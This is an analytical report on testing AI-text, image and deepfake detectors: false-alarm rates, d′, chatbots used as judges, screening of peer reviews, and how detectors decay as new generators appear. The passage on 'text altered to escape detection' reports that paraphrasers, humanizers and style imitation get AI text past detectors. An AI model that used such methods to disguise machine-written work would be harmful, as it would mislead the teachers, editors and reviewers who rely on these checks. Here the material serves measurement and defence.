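| Originality.ai | 19 | 1 | 53 | 29 |

All three detectors catch nearly all plain AI text, so a vendor who tested only such text could advertise a hit rate above 99%. When AI models imitated a writer, which requires no special software, each detector missed at least a quarter of the scientific passages. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages in which Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated a writer. Originality.ai wrongly flagged about 10% of the human-written fiction, which accounted for 16 of its 19 false alarms.

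Lee counted "mixed" verdicts as misses because no passage was a mixture. Counting them as hits would cut Pangram's misses on imitated text from 30 to 18. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero gave a mixed verdict on a human passage, so in this test a user could have treated "mixed" as a flag without adding false alarms. The 495 human texts aren't independent, because each author contributed five. Counting authors instead of texts raises the upper bound on the false-alarm rate from 0.6% to 3% for the two detectors that had none.

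Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, published an evaluation in September 2026 that used private writing samples, which no model could have memorised. According to Desai and colleagues, it found Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra competitive with commercial detectors, which agrees with their own results. Agreement between Desai and colleagues, Lee, and Jabarian and Imas is weaker evidence, because the first study reuses many of the texts from the other two. If one of those earlier datasets contains unusually easy human writing, it will raise the detectors' scores in both the original study and the later one.

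Vendors' own comparisons deserve less weight than academic ones, but GPTZero makes a fair complaint about the latter. It points out that Russell and colleagues tested a January 2025 version of its detector in their study of expert readers but did not name the version in the paper. A reader could easily assume the result applies to GPTZero's current detector.

### Text altered to escape detection

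People who want to hide their use of AI can paraphrase the text with another program or run it through a "humanizer", a tool sold for making AI text pass as human. Freely available detectors perform poorly on text altered in these ways. Tufts, Zhao and Li tested seven detectors on unfamiliar models and kinds of text in *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*. They found that even moderate effort was often enough to evade detection, and they argue for reporting the hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate.

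*WAVEDETECT* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on texts from the RAID benchmark, which includes paraphrases, swapped synonyms and characters replaced by lookalikes.

| Detector | AUC | Hit rate at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.84 | 36% |
| RADAR | 0.83 | 0.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.77 | 0.4% |
| WaveDetect, trained without altered text | 0.84 | 8% |
| WaveDetect, trained with altered text | 0.98 | 55% |

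Binoculars and RADAR have almost the same AUC, but at a threshold strict enough for accusing people, Binoculars catches about 40 times as many AI texts. The last two rows are two versions of the detector Liu and colleagues built. Much of the detector's advantage comes from training on the same kinds of alteration used in the test, so the result doesn't show how it would handle a new kind.

Evidence on commercial detectors is more limited. A forum post, *one pager brief on pangram labs*, reproduces a table showing that GPTZero's hit rate falls from 96% on plain AI text to 35% on humanized text. An earlier Pangram model's rate falls from 100% to 73%, while the rate for a Pangram model trained against humanizers falls only to 94%. The figures appear to come from Pangram's own research, and the table gives no false-alarm rates. The table is good evidence that humanizers work against detectors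 not trained to catch them, but weak evidence of how the companies rank today.

Anyone who claims that a detector "works on paraphrased text" should name the paraphrasing tool, say whether the developer had access to it, and give the false-alarm rate at the threshold used to get that result.

### Asking a language model

In May 2026, someone accused a finalist for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. Granta, the literary magazine that had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine for doing so. The writer was later cleared and won the prize. Desai and colleagues write that Granta was not naive, only a few months early. That is fair for the newest models, but a chatbot's answer is weak evidence unless someone has measured the error rates of that model with those instructions.

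Laubrock examined what lies behind such answers in a preprint of November 2026. Besides pilot work with commercial chatbots, Laubrock tested six small open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The models judged three sets of German texts: student chat messages cut to 25 words, segments of local newspaper articles, and summaries of textbook chapters. Laubrock used the probabilities that each model assigned to the answers "AI" and "human" as a confidence rating, and could then calculate d′ from the AUC even for a model that nearly always gave the same answer. In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave one answer to more than 95% of the texts.

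The study then tried to shift the models' bias by reversing the order in which the question named the two answers and by stating that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. If signal detection theory describes these judgements, such changes should move the criterion without changing d′. Laubrock reports that this held approximately. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons. The criterion had little room to move where a model gave the same answer to almost every text.

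The order of the answers could greatly affect the results. The untuned version of OLMo 2 labelled 89% of the chat messages as AI with one order and none with the other, so testing only one order would have given a misleading result.

An ideal judge would also respond to the stated share. Raising it from 20% to 80% changes the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, so the judge's odds for every text should become 16 times as high. The untuned models adjusted by less than this, and most of the post-trained ones by more. A teacher who tells a chatbot that half the class probably cheated may therefore get more accusations for the same essays than correct use of that information would justify. If the teacher then treats the chatbot's answer as independent evidence, they also count their own suspicion twice.

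Changing the criterion could not rescue these models, because most had a d′ at or below zero. These are the values for the post-trained versions, used as chatbots:

| Model | Chat messages | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.66 | −0.28 | −0.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −1.09 | −0.01 | +0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.76 | −1.30 | −0.27 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +0.03 | −0.34 | −0.16 |
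| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.54 | −0.26 | +0.03 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.06 | −0.23 | −0.32 |

At a d′ of −1.30, Qwen3 rates the AI text as more AI-like than the human text in only about 18% of random pairs. Its ratings distinguish the two kinds of text but in the wrong direction, like those of viewers who take StyleGAN faces for real ones. Reversing its answers would therefore produce a fairly good detector of AI newspaper text.

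A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached a d′ of 1.73 on the chat messages and was almost perfect on the other two sets, so the texts contained plenty of usable evidence. Most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI, although verbs were more common in the AI-written chat messages than in the students' messages. Sixteen correctly labelled examples improved most of the models on the chat messages, but two examples hardly helped. On identical questions, post-training lowered d′ by an average of 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56).

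Clues to AI writing can also point the opposite way in a different kind of text. When Laubrock trained OLMo 2 on about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news articles, the model improved on the newspaper segments and the textbook summaries, but it ranked AI and human texts the wrong way round on the chat messages. A good result on essays therefore doesn't guarantee a good result on emails, which was also the weakness in Workado's claim.

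These findings don't contradict the near-perfect scores of the largest models. Laubrock's six models are far smaller, and the chat messages are 25 words long, while the documents used by Desai and colleagues average 751. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly classified the prose of 84% of the documents in Desai and colleagues' mostly English sample, but in Laubrock's pilot it labelled at most 14% of its own German chat messages as AI.

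Instructions affect even the best models. Desai and colleagues also asked whether a person or an AI model had supplied a document's ideas. With a bare question, GPT-6.1 Sol caught 98.9% of the AI ideas but wrongly flagged 22.9% of the human ones. With detailed instructions, the rates were 95.6% and 2.2%. This raised d′ from 3.0 to 3.7 and moved c from −0.77 to +0.15, so the model became better at telling the two apart and less inclined to answer "AI". Someone who types a one-line question into a chatbot shouldn't expect the error rates in the published table.

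As in the portrait study, the models' explanations are weak evidence of how they reach their verdicts. About one in ten of Claude Opus 5.5's explanations for human texts included the argument that a date in the text placed it before AI writing tools existed. For human work that AI had rewritten, its verdicts on the prose were correct 80% of the time overall, but only 35% of the time when it used this argument. Yet changing every year in 190 documents to 2026 altered hardly any verdicts. The model seems to have used the date mostly to justify verdicts that other features of the text had already determined.

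### Screening papers and peer reviews

Academic conferences and journals have a strong reason to use detectors. In November 2025, Pangram estimated that 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR, a large AI conference, were AI-generated. When Desai and colleagues collected 1,559 public reviews from 47 journals in autumn 2026, Pangram flagged 770 of them. Both figures are based on flags that were not checked against known authorship, but if the false-alarm rate was close to the measured rate, false alarms would account for only a tiny part of either figure.

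Opinions differ sharply on whether the detectors are good enough. Patrick Traynor and colleagues examined how commercial tools perform on scientific writing and called them "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts", according to the University of Florida's *Watching the detectors*. The answer depends on the detector and on what happens after it flags a text.

Suppose a conference receives 20,000 papers and nearly all are human-written. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the standard in many research papers, a detector would wrongly flag about 200 of them. At Pangram's upper bound of 0.03%, it would wrongly flag about six. Six false flags do little harm if an editor only asks for drafts and notes, but may be too many if the conference automatically rejects flagged papers. To expect fewer than one false flag, the organisers need a false-alarm rate below 0.005%. Showing that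 a detector meets this limit would require testing it on about 60,000 human-written papers without a false alarm.

No published test comes close to that for papers. The corpus of Desai and colleagues contains 11,689 human texts, but only 19 are complete research papers, all from one dataset. It also includes abstracts and excerpts from other sources. A detector that flags none of the 19 papers could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 15%. Peer reviews are much better covered, with more than 2,600 human-written reviews in four datasets. If the exclusions removed none of these reviews, the upper bound on Pangram's false-alarm rate for reviews is about 0.1%, or somewhat more if the datasets overlap.

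A conference can get better evidence from its own archive. Papers submitted before November 2022 are almost certainly free of chatbot text, and they match current submissions in length, subject and format. The organisers could run the detector on all of them, using the version and threshold they plan to adopt, and report the flags separately for authors from different countries. Writing habits have changed since 2022, partly because people now read so much AI text, so the archive may understate the false-positive rate for new papers.

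Even if a detector never flagged human writing, an unflagged paper could still be AI-written. In Lee's test for Epoch AI, each detector missed about a quarter of the scientific passages that a model wrote after seeing five samples of someone's style. An author who supplies such samples will often avoid detection, so screening mostly catches careless users.

Many venues let reviewers polish their wording with AI but not have AI do the reviewing. Saha and colleagues argued in 2026 that such policies are currently not enforceable. Checking for AI-written prose doesn't help, because the best general models flag more than 80% of human texts that AI has rewritten. Checking whether the ideas came from a person is closer to what the policies require, and the same models correctly attributed the ideas to a person for 97% to 98% of such texts. But at that error rate, a conference that relied on this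 check for 10,000 human-written, AI-polished reviews would wrongly accuse 200 to 340 reviewers.

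## Measuring how fast a result goes out of date

A detector's error rates measure its performance on the generators in its test. When a new generator comes out, the detector may catch its output as easily as before or miss most of it, and the published figures can't show which. Researchers call a change in the material a detector judges "drift" and the resulting loss of performance "decay". Synthetic items change with each new generator, and authentic items change as people pick up new habits.

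### Freezing the detector

To measure decay, a researcher keeps the detector and its threshold fixed and tests it on items from each generator in order of release. For a commercial product, the researcher records the version number, and for a general AI model, the exact instructions as well. The researcher should give every generator the same prompts and process all the output in the same way, because otherwise a change in the test can look like decay. The researcher then reports the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the AUC separately for each generator.

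Suppose a detector has a d′ of 4.65 on the generators that existed when its developer set the threshold, and the developer allowed 1% false alarms. The threshold is then 2.33 standard deviations above the average for authentic items. A new generator makes more realistic fakes, and d′ falls to 2. With bell curves of equal width, the results are:

| | Older generators | New generator |
|---|---|---|
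| d′ | 4.65 | 2.00 |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 1% |
| Hit rate | 99% | 37% |
| AUC | 0.999 | 0.92 |
| c | 0 | +1.33 |

The false-alarm rate stays the same because neither the authentic items nor the threshold has changed. The AUC is still fairly high. Only the hit rate shows that the detector now misses almost two thirds of the new fakes. To catch 99% of them again, the detector would need a threshold so low that it also flagged 63% of authentic items.

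When new fakes come closer to the authentic items, the midpoint between the two averages moves, so the criterion c rises even though the threshold hasn't changed. In a study of decay, a higher c therefore doesn't mean that the detector has become more cautious.

As a detector goes out of date, its clean results lose much more of their value than its flags do. A flag used to multiply the odds that an item was synthetic by 99, and for the new generator it still multiplies them by 37. A clean result used to cut those odds to about a hundredth of what they were, but for the new generator it cuts them only to about two-thirds. A newsroom that treats an unflagged clip as checked now has very little evidence from the detector that the clip is authentic.

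How quickly users notice the drop in a detector's hit rate depends on how quickly people adopt the new generator. The overall hit rate is still 93% if the new generator makes 10% of the fakes in circulation, but it falls to 68% when the generator makes half of them.

### Testing in order of release

AI-GenBench, an image benchmark that Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues (2025) use in *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors*, trains and tests detectors on generators in order of release. Many other benchmarks ignore release dates, so a detector may be trained on images from a 2024 generator and then tested on images from a 2019 one. AI-GenBench sorts 36 generators released between 2017 and 2024 into nine groups of four. The detector is trained on the first group and tested on the second, then trained on the first two and tested on the third, and so on. Each step also checks whether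 the detector still recognises images from the older generators, because neural networks often get worse at earlier tasks when they are trained on new ones.

This protocol simulates a developer who retrains regularly, so it measures how much performance drops between one update and the next. A detector that is never retrained would usually do worse. Pellegrini and colleagues trained four neural networks with the benchmark's standard procedure and got an average AUC of 0.90 on the next group of generators. When they trained the networks on images that had gone through up to three rounds of JPEG compression, as shared images often do, the average rose to 0.93. The benchmark's test images go through similar compression, so part of that gain may come from matching the test.

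AUC is the benchmark's main measure, and it makes the remaining decay look small. If a detector's scores for real and fake media follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.93 means it catches about 42% of fakes when it wrongly flags 1% of real items. Averaging over the eight steps can also hide a sudden failure. A detector with an AUC of 0.98 at seven steps and 0.58 at the eighth would also average 0.93.

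### Twenty-three language models

The most detailed study of decay in text detectors is *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, October 2026). The researchers took 4,000 abstracts that PNAS published between 2009 and 2018, long before ChatGPT. They had 23 model versions rewrite each one, using models that OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba released between June 2023 and August 2026. Each model first reduced the abstract to its key points and then wrote a new abstract from them.

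Nakajima and Mizuno then trained detectors on these texts and set each threshold to flag 1% of about 31,000 other human abstracts, which no detector had trained on. Detectors trained on the version being tested had a median hit rate of 99.9%. A more realistic test uses detectors trained only on the same company's earlier versions. The table shows some of those results, with d′ calculated from the hit rate and a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%.

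| New version | Hit rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 99.2% | 4.7 |
| First Qwen3 version (Alibaba) | 94.7% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 85.5% | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 26.6% | 1.7 |
| Muse-Glimmer (Meta) | 3.8% | 0.6 |

For 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors, the hit rate stayed above 85%. It collapsed for the other two, GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, each the first of a new family in the study. The detector for Meta's models caught 99% of rewrites by Llama 4 but fewer than 4% of those by its successor, Muse-Glimmer. A forecast of steady decline based on the earlier results, such as "the detector loses two points a year", would have missed this drop.

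A detector that is never updated can end up flagging human text more often than machine text. The one trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites from GPT-5 or any later OpenAI version, but flagged 1% of human abstracts. The detector trained only on Qwen2.5, however, still caught 86% of the rewrites by Qwen3.8. Detectors trained on newer models can also miss text from older ones. Those trained on the three newest OpenAI versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites, so replacing old training data with new may leave a detector unable to recognise older text that is still in circulation.

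#### Vocabulary distance

Nakajima and Mizuno looked for something that would predict these failures and found that differences in vocabulary did so fairly well. They counted how often each word appeared in each version's rewrites. To compare two versions with word frequencies *P* and *Q*, they first averaged them into a mixture *M* and then calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ × Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ × Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)

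The sums run over all words. The result is 0 if both versions use every word equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. For example, suppose the only two words are "key" and "crucial". If "key" makes up 60% of the words in one version and 40% in the other, the divergence is 0.03. If the shares are 90% and 10%, it is 0.53.

Across all 253 pairs of versions, the more their vocabularies differed, the less well a detector trained on one version tended to work on the other (rank correlation −0.85). This was true both within and between companies, and after adjusting for the time between releases. A detector trained on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Llama 3.3, which is from a different company. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most in vocabulary from their nearest predecessors.

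This could serve as an easy early warning, since anyone can collect a few hundred rewrites from a new model and count the words. But Nakajima and Mizuno found the pattern after the fact, and two collapses are too few to set a reliable alarm level. The distance also can't show that vocabulary causes the failures, because other features of the writing probably change with it.

#### Covering every version at once

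A journal that held rewrites from all 23 versions could combine them in several ways, such as running 23 separate detectors and flagging an abstract if any of them did, or training one detector on a mixture. The table shows how these options performed on human abstracts and on rewrites from Muse-Glimmer, the newest version and the hardest to detect. The last row shows the commercial detector Pangram, and d′ is calculated from the two rates.

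| Screen | Human abstracts flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 detectors, each set to 1% false alarms | 11.9% | 1.4% | 3.4 |
| One detector trained on a mixture | 0.8% | 33.8% | 2.8 |
| 23 detectors, set to about 1% jointly | about 1% | about 17% | about 3.3 |
| Pangram 3.3.2 | 0.02% | 79.8% | about 2.7 |

Each of the 23 detectors flags 1% of human abstracts. If their mistakes were independent, at least one detector would flag 1 − 0.99<sup>23</sup>, or 21%, of human abstracts. Their mistakes partly overlap, so the actual figure is 11.9%. The single detector avoids this buildup of false alarms but misses a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though its training data included some of them.

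Nakajima and Mizuno raised the thresholds of the 23 detectors until together they flagged about as many human abstracts as the single detector. This screen, shown in the third row, missed half as many Muse-Glimmer rewrites as the single detector did, and its median hit rate across all versions was 99.3%. That is better than the paper's summary suggests, since the summary presents the results as a choice between two kinds of error. The first and third rows have similar values of d′ because they show the same detectors with different thresholds. The single detector discriminates less well on Muse-Glimmer.

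The training data for each of the first three screens included some rewrites by Muse-Glimmer. Before the single detector was trained on any Muse-Glimmer rewrites, it missed more than half of them, no matter how many versions from the previous year it had seen. Before the 23rd detector was added, the other 22 missed 18%.

#### A commercial detector

Pangram flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts. Its miss rate ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer, even though Nakajima and Mizuno counted the label "AI-assisted" as a hit. Lee had tested this version of Pangram in July 2026 and Muse-Glimmer came out in August, so the detector can hardly have been trained on that model's output. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) also found that, soon after GPT-5.4 was released, the same version of Pangram labelled only 34% of that model's texts as AI-written or AI-assisted,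 although it had been almost perfect on older models.

The strict threshold is part of the problem. Under the bell-curve model, Pangram would catch roughly as many Muse-Glimmer rewrites as the single detector if its threshold allowed a 1% false alarm rate. But that estimate is weakly supported because it relies on a single false alarm, and many institutions would not accept the extra false accusations.

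Misses also differed between fields, from 27% of rewrites in the social sciences to 45% in the health sciences. A conference or journal that screens with such a detector therefore treats authors differently depending on which model they used and what they write about. This matters when the penalty is severe, as it was in 2026 when the AI conference NeurIPS screened every submission to its position-paper track with Pangram and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review.

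Pangram withdrew version 3.3.2 on 30 September 2026, so these figures don't describe its current detector. Version 4.1's near-perfect scores came two months later and on other material, and they don't show how it will do on the next unfamiliar model. The study covers only one journal's abstracts and one way of rewriting them, and it leaves out Anthropic's and Google's models. The exact hit rates may not carry over to essays or emails, but any text detector should be tested for a sudden collapse after a single release.

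### Six months of deepfake videos

In *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (2025), Richings, Leblanc and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London measured the decay in detector performance with two versions of DeepSpeak, a collection of real and fake webcam videos. They trained one detector on version 1.1 and another on version 2.0, then tested each on both versions. The false-alarm rates and d′ below are calculated from their results.

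| Trained on | Tested on | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | AUC | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 98.7% | 2.7% | 0.997 | 4.2 |
| 1.1 | 2.0 | 64.2% | 4.2% | 0.902 | 2.1 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 99.2% | 0.3% | 0.998 | 5.2 |
| 2.0 | 1.1 | 97.8% | 24.2% | 0.945 | 2.7 |

The older detector's results resemble those in the worked example. Its false-alarm rate hardly changed and its AUC stayed above 0.9, but it missed more than a third of the newer fakes. Richings and colleagues attribute the loss to about six months of progress in generators.

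Some of the loss may come from a new kind of fake. About half of the fakes in version 2.0 are "avatars", videos that a program makes from a single still picture, and version 1.1 contains none. If the older detector still caught 99% of the face swaps and altered lip movements, a hit rate of about 30% on avatars would account for the whole decline. The test can't separate the effect of better fakes from the effect of this new kind. Both make the detector less useful, but only the first would show how fast detectors for a given technique go out of date.

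The last row of the table shows a different failure, in which the newer detector caught nearly all the older fakes but also flagged almost a quarter of the authentic videos in version 1.1. The two collections show different people, and something about the older recordings apparently caused these false alarms. Changes in authentic material can therefore also be mistaken for decay. A cleaner design would test each detector on the same authentic videos every time and change only the fakes.

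The 69.5% accuracy in the second row depends on the mix of authentic and fake videos in the test as well as on the detector. The paper's list of test videos is 57% authentic, but its accuracy and precision figures imply that only about 17% of the scored videos were authentic. With equal numbers of authentic and fake videos, the same error rates on each type would give an accuracy of 80%.

Richings and colleagues also asked how much new material a developer needs to repair an old detector. With videos of only a few dozen new people, it was better to continue training the old detector, but with about 100 people or more, it was better to start again from a network trained on ordinary pictures. The old detector's earlier training seemed to make it harder to retrain, especially on avatars, which were not in its original training data.

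### Images circulating on X

Laboratory collections can't show whether decay affects the fakes that people share. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, used images from X (formerly Twitter), where volunteers write Community Notes to correct misleading posts. They collected 10,866 images from 2023 to 2025 that they classified as AI-generated. For comparison, they matched each year's images with an equal number of real ones that people had posted with false captions. They tested three specialised detectors and three general AI models on all the images without further training.

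| System | Hit rate, early 2023 | Hit rate, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RINE (detector) | 74.7% | 39.3% |
| BFree (detector) | 70.7% | 41.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B (general model) | 82.2% | 62.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (general model) | 61.1% | 45.7% |

Hit rates also fell for the other two systems, RINE and Gemma, while false-alarm rates changed little. If half the images in each period were AI-generated, RINE's accuracy figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 26% at the start and 31% at the end. Its d′ would then have fallen from 1.3 to 0.2, leaving it barely able to tell AI-generated images from real ones. Gemma's d′ would have fallen from 1.4 to 0.8, with its false-alarm rate steady at about 31%.

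The labels are less reliable than in a laboratory. Chrysidis and colleagues assigned them by searching the notes for key words and using Gemma 3, which was also tested as a detector but could read the post and the note as well when labelling. They checked by hand 100 of the images labelled AI-generated and agreed with 91% of the labels. Mistakes of that size lower every hit rate but can't explain the trend. More than 80% of the late-2025 labels would have to be wrong to produce RINE's decline without any real decay.

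A more plausible complication is that the general models may have been trained on some of the older images, which would raise their early scores and make the later decline look steeper. The people who write notes may also have begun to catch more convincing images. These possibilities make it harder to convert the decline into a rate of decay, but they don't make a frozen detector any safer to use.

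### Does the age of a generator matter?

In *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, Biswas (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that a generator's age has no independent effect. He tests whether a detector's scores can be read as probabilities, so that about 90% of the items scored 0.9 are fake, using 21 generators from 2016 to 2024. Calibration error is the difference between the scores and the true shares of fakes. For the raw scores, this error was somewhat larger on newer generators, with a correlation of 0.30. The correlation was 0.01 after Biswas controlled for the detector's AUC on each generator, which he calls competence.

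This doesn't contradict the studies of decay. AUC is one of the quantities that decay, so holding it constant removes most of the effect that those studies measure. In the same data, newer generators were somewhat harder to detect (a correlation of −0.30 between release date and AUC). Biswas shows that if two generators are equally hard for a detector, the newer one doesn't distort the detector's raw scores more.

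Even that narrower claim is uncertain. In practice, a developer corrects the scores once, on known generators, and then applies the same correction to new generators. For scores corrected this way, the correlation between age and calibration error was 0.36 both before and after controlling for AUC. Biswas correctly calls this non-significant, but with only 21 generators a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

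His results do support the claim that a detector fails on generators that differ from those it trained on. The main detector had trained on face swaps, and its average AUC was 0.91 on the six face-swapping generators, including one from 2016 and three from 2023. It averaged 0.64 on programs that animate a face and 0.63 on those that create a whole new one, though several of these programs were older than the 2023 face swaps. For text, Nakajima and Mizuno also found no clear relation between Pangram's misses and the generators' release dates (a rank correlation of 0.25). Newer generators are more likely to differ from those a detector trained on, but the decision to retest should depend more on how different a new generator is and how many people use it than on how many months have passed.

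### The decline in human performance

Results about people also go out of date. Das's figures for Epoch AI fell from 71% for images from early Midjourney models to 54% for images from models released since 2025, which suggests that AI images have become much harder for US adults to spot. If these are hit rates, measuring ability also requires a false-alarm rate.

The size of the decline may be recoverable without that number. If the participants saw old and new AI images mixed with the same real photographs, there is only one false-alarm rate, and it cancels out when one d′ is subtracted from the other:

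change in d′ = z(54%) − z(71%) = 0.10 − 0.55 = −0.45

The level of d′ still depends on the false-alarm rate. It would have fallen from about 1.4 to 0.9 if the false-alarm rate were 20%, and from 0.55 to 0.10 if it were 50%.

If the two figures came from separate tests with separate photographs, even the decline would be uncertain. False-alarm rates of 45% in the first test and 28% in the second would give a d′ of 0.68 in both, and the whole drop would come from people becoming more reluctant to answer "AI".

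Older synthetic images can also be harder for people to detect than newer ones. In Microsoft's quiz, players recognized 45% of the images from generative adversarial networks, an older technique, compared with 63% of the AI images overall, according to PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025). The researchers thought that training data influenced how an image looks more than the type of model did.

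A study of decline in people's ability to detect synthetic images should therefore show everyone, in the same session, old and new AI images made from the same prompts and mixed with one set of real photographs. If researchers repeat the study a year later with new participants, the old images also act as a control. A change in d′ for the old images would show that people had changed, perhaps because they had seen more AI images.

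### When human writing changes

The decay described so far comes from new generators and mostly appears as misses. Changes in authentic material instead cause false alarms, which are worse in many settings.

Ren and colleagues demonstrated this with abstracts from arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers. They used an existing method that uses the frequency of certain words to estimate the share of sentences in a collection that AI wrote. When they trained it on abstracts from 2010 and applied it to abstracts from 2020, it estimated that AI had written 15.1% of the sentences. The true share must have been close to zero, since ChatGPT was still two years away. The estimate was too high because scientists had changed how they wrote between 2010 and 2020.

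The method estimates a share for a whole collection, so 15.1% is not the false-alarm rate of a detector that judges single texts. But a small shift in human writing can raise that rate a lot when the detector's threshold is strict. Suppose a detector flags 1% of human texts. If human writing then moves half a standard deviation toward "AI" on the detector's scale, the false-alarm rate rises to 3.4%, and a shift of a full standard deviation raises it to 9.2%.

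Human writing may be changing faster now than between 2010 and 2020, as people pick up habits from AI text. The change is also harder to measure, because little recent writing is certain to be human. The human abstracts in Nakajima and Mizuno's study all date from 2018 or earlier, so Pangram's single false alarm in 5,000 doesn't show how often it wrongly flags scientists who write in the style of 2026.

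### Monitoring without labels

In daily use, nobody knows which items are synthetic, so a fall in the share of items flagged could mean that the detector is getting worse or that fakes are becoming rarer. In the worked example, with a base rate of 2%, the detector at first flags about 3.0% of all items. That share falls to 1.7% if everyone switches to the new generator, but it would also fall to 1.7% if the detector worked as well as ever and the base rate dropped to 0.7%. A platform could easily report that fakes were becoming rarer when its detector was failing.

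Biswas tested whether the detector's scores contain a better warning. One candidate is predictive entropy, which measures how undecided a score is. For a score *p* between 0 and 1, it is

−*p* log₂(*p*) − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The entropy of a score equals 1 when the score is 0.5 and about 0.08 when it is 0.99 or 0.01. If the average entropy rises, the detector's scores have become less certain. For three detectors, the correlation between average entropy and AUC across generators was −0.84, −0.95 and −0.38, so higher entropy went with poorer detection on all three, though only weakly on the third. For the first detector, entropy also separated the 14 generators whose scores had become seriously misleading from the other seven almost perfectly.

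Another candidate, the distance between the distribution of scores and that of a reference set of known items, did worse. Biswas found that a larger distance went with better detection on one detector (a correlation of +0.96) but worse detection on the other two (−0.34 and −0.94). An alarm tuned on the first detector would flag the wrong generators on the others.

An entropy alarm also misses a new generator whose fakes look so authentic that the detector scores them near 0, because such scores have low entropy. The test conditions were also favourable, since each batch contained only one generator's fakes and about 83% of the frames were fake. On a platform where 2% of items are synthetic and come from many generators, one new generator would hardly change the average.

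Ren and colleagues let the detector adapt to unlabelled material. Their main method starts with texts known to be written by people and a large batch of new submissions, some human and some AI. It trains a classifier to label all the known human texts as human, but as few of the new ones as possible. New human texts are still labelled human because they resemble the known ones. AI texts resemble one another, even if they come from an unfamiliar model, so the classifier can learn to separate them as a group. Ren and colleagues report that the method worked well on text from new models.

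The method assumes that human writing has not changed. If it has, the classifier may label the new human style as AI. Ren and colleagues handle that case by using known AI texts as the reference instead, but that assumes AI writing has not changed. When both have changed, unlabelled text alone can't show which group is which. The method also makes the verdict on one author's text depend on what else was in the batch, which would be hard to defend in a disciplinary hearing.

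Label-free signals are therefore useful for deciding when to test again. A claim about error rates still needs items with known answers.

### When to retest

Three companies alone released the 23 versions that Nakajima and Mizuno tested, about one every seven weeks for 38 months. Repeating a full study at that pace is unrealistic, but a frozen detector only needs to be tested on each new generator's fakes, because its scores on authentic items don't change.

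Testing a detector on fifty items from the new generator, all from different prompts, is enough to reveal a collapse in its hit rate. If the detector used to catch 99% of synthetic items and three or more misses trigger an alarm, the chance of a false alarm is 1.4% when nothing has changed. The chance of detecting a drop is 89% if the hit rate has fallen to 90%, and nearly 100% if it has fallen to 80%. At the hit rates that Nakajima and Mizuno found for GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, the first handful of texts would have been enough. A detector that started with a lower hit rate needs a test with more items and more misses allowed before the alarm.

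Other changes call for other tests:

| What has happened | What to test |
|---|---|
| A new generator, or a major new version, comes into use | 50 of its items, with the detector and threshold unchanged |
| The detector's version, threshold or instructions change | Everything, including authentic items and fakes from older generators |
| A year has passed since the last authentic items were collected | At least 300 new authentic items of known origin |
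| The share of flags, the entropy or the vocabulary of submissions shifts | A sample of current items whose origin someone can establish |

The yearly interval is a judgement, since nobody has measured how fast false alarms are rising in current writing. The rule of three requires at least 300 items to support a claim of under 1% false alarms. Users of a commercial detector should also run the same set of private files through it every month. If the scores change, the company has changed the product, even if it didn't announce an update.

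If the detector fails the 50-item test but its false-alarm rate has not risen, users can still treat a flag as evidence that an item is synthetic. They should not treat the absence of a flag as evidence that an item is authentic until the developer has retrained the detector and someone has repeated the full test.

A claim about a detector's accuracy should name the newest generator in the test, for example: "Version 3 caught 99% of abstracts rewritten by models up to Llama 4, at 1% false alarms, and has not been tested on later ones." Readers can't judge from the date alone whether a result still holds, because a detector can work on two years of new generators and fail on the next one.
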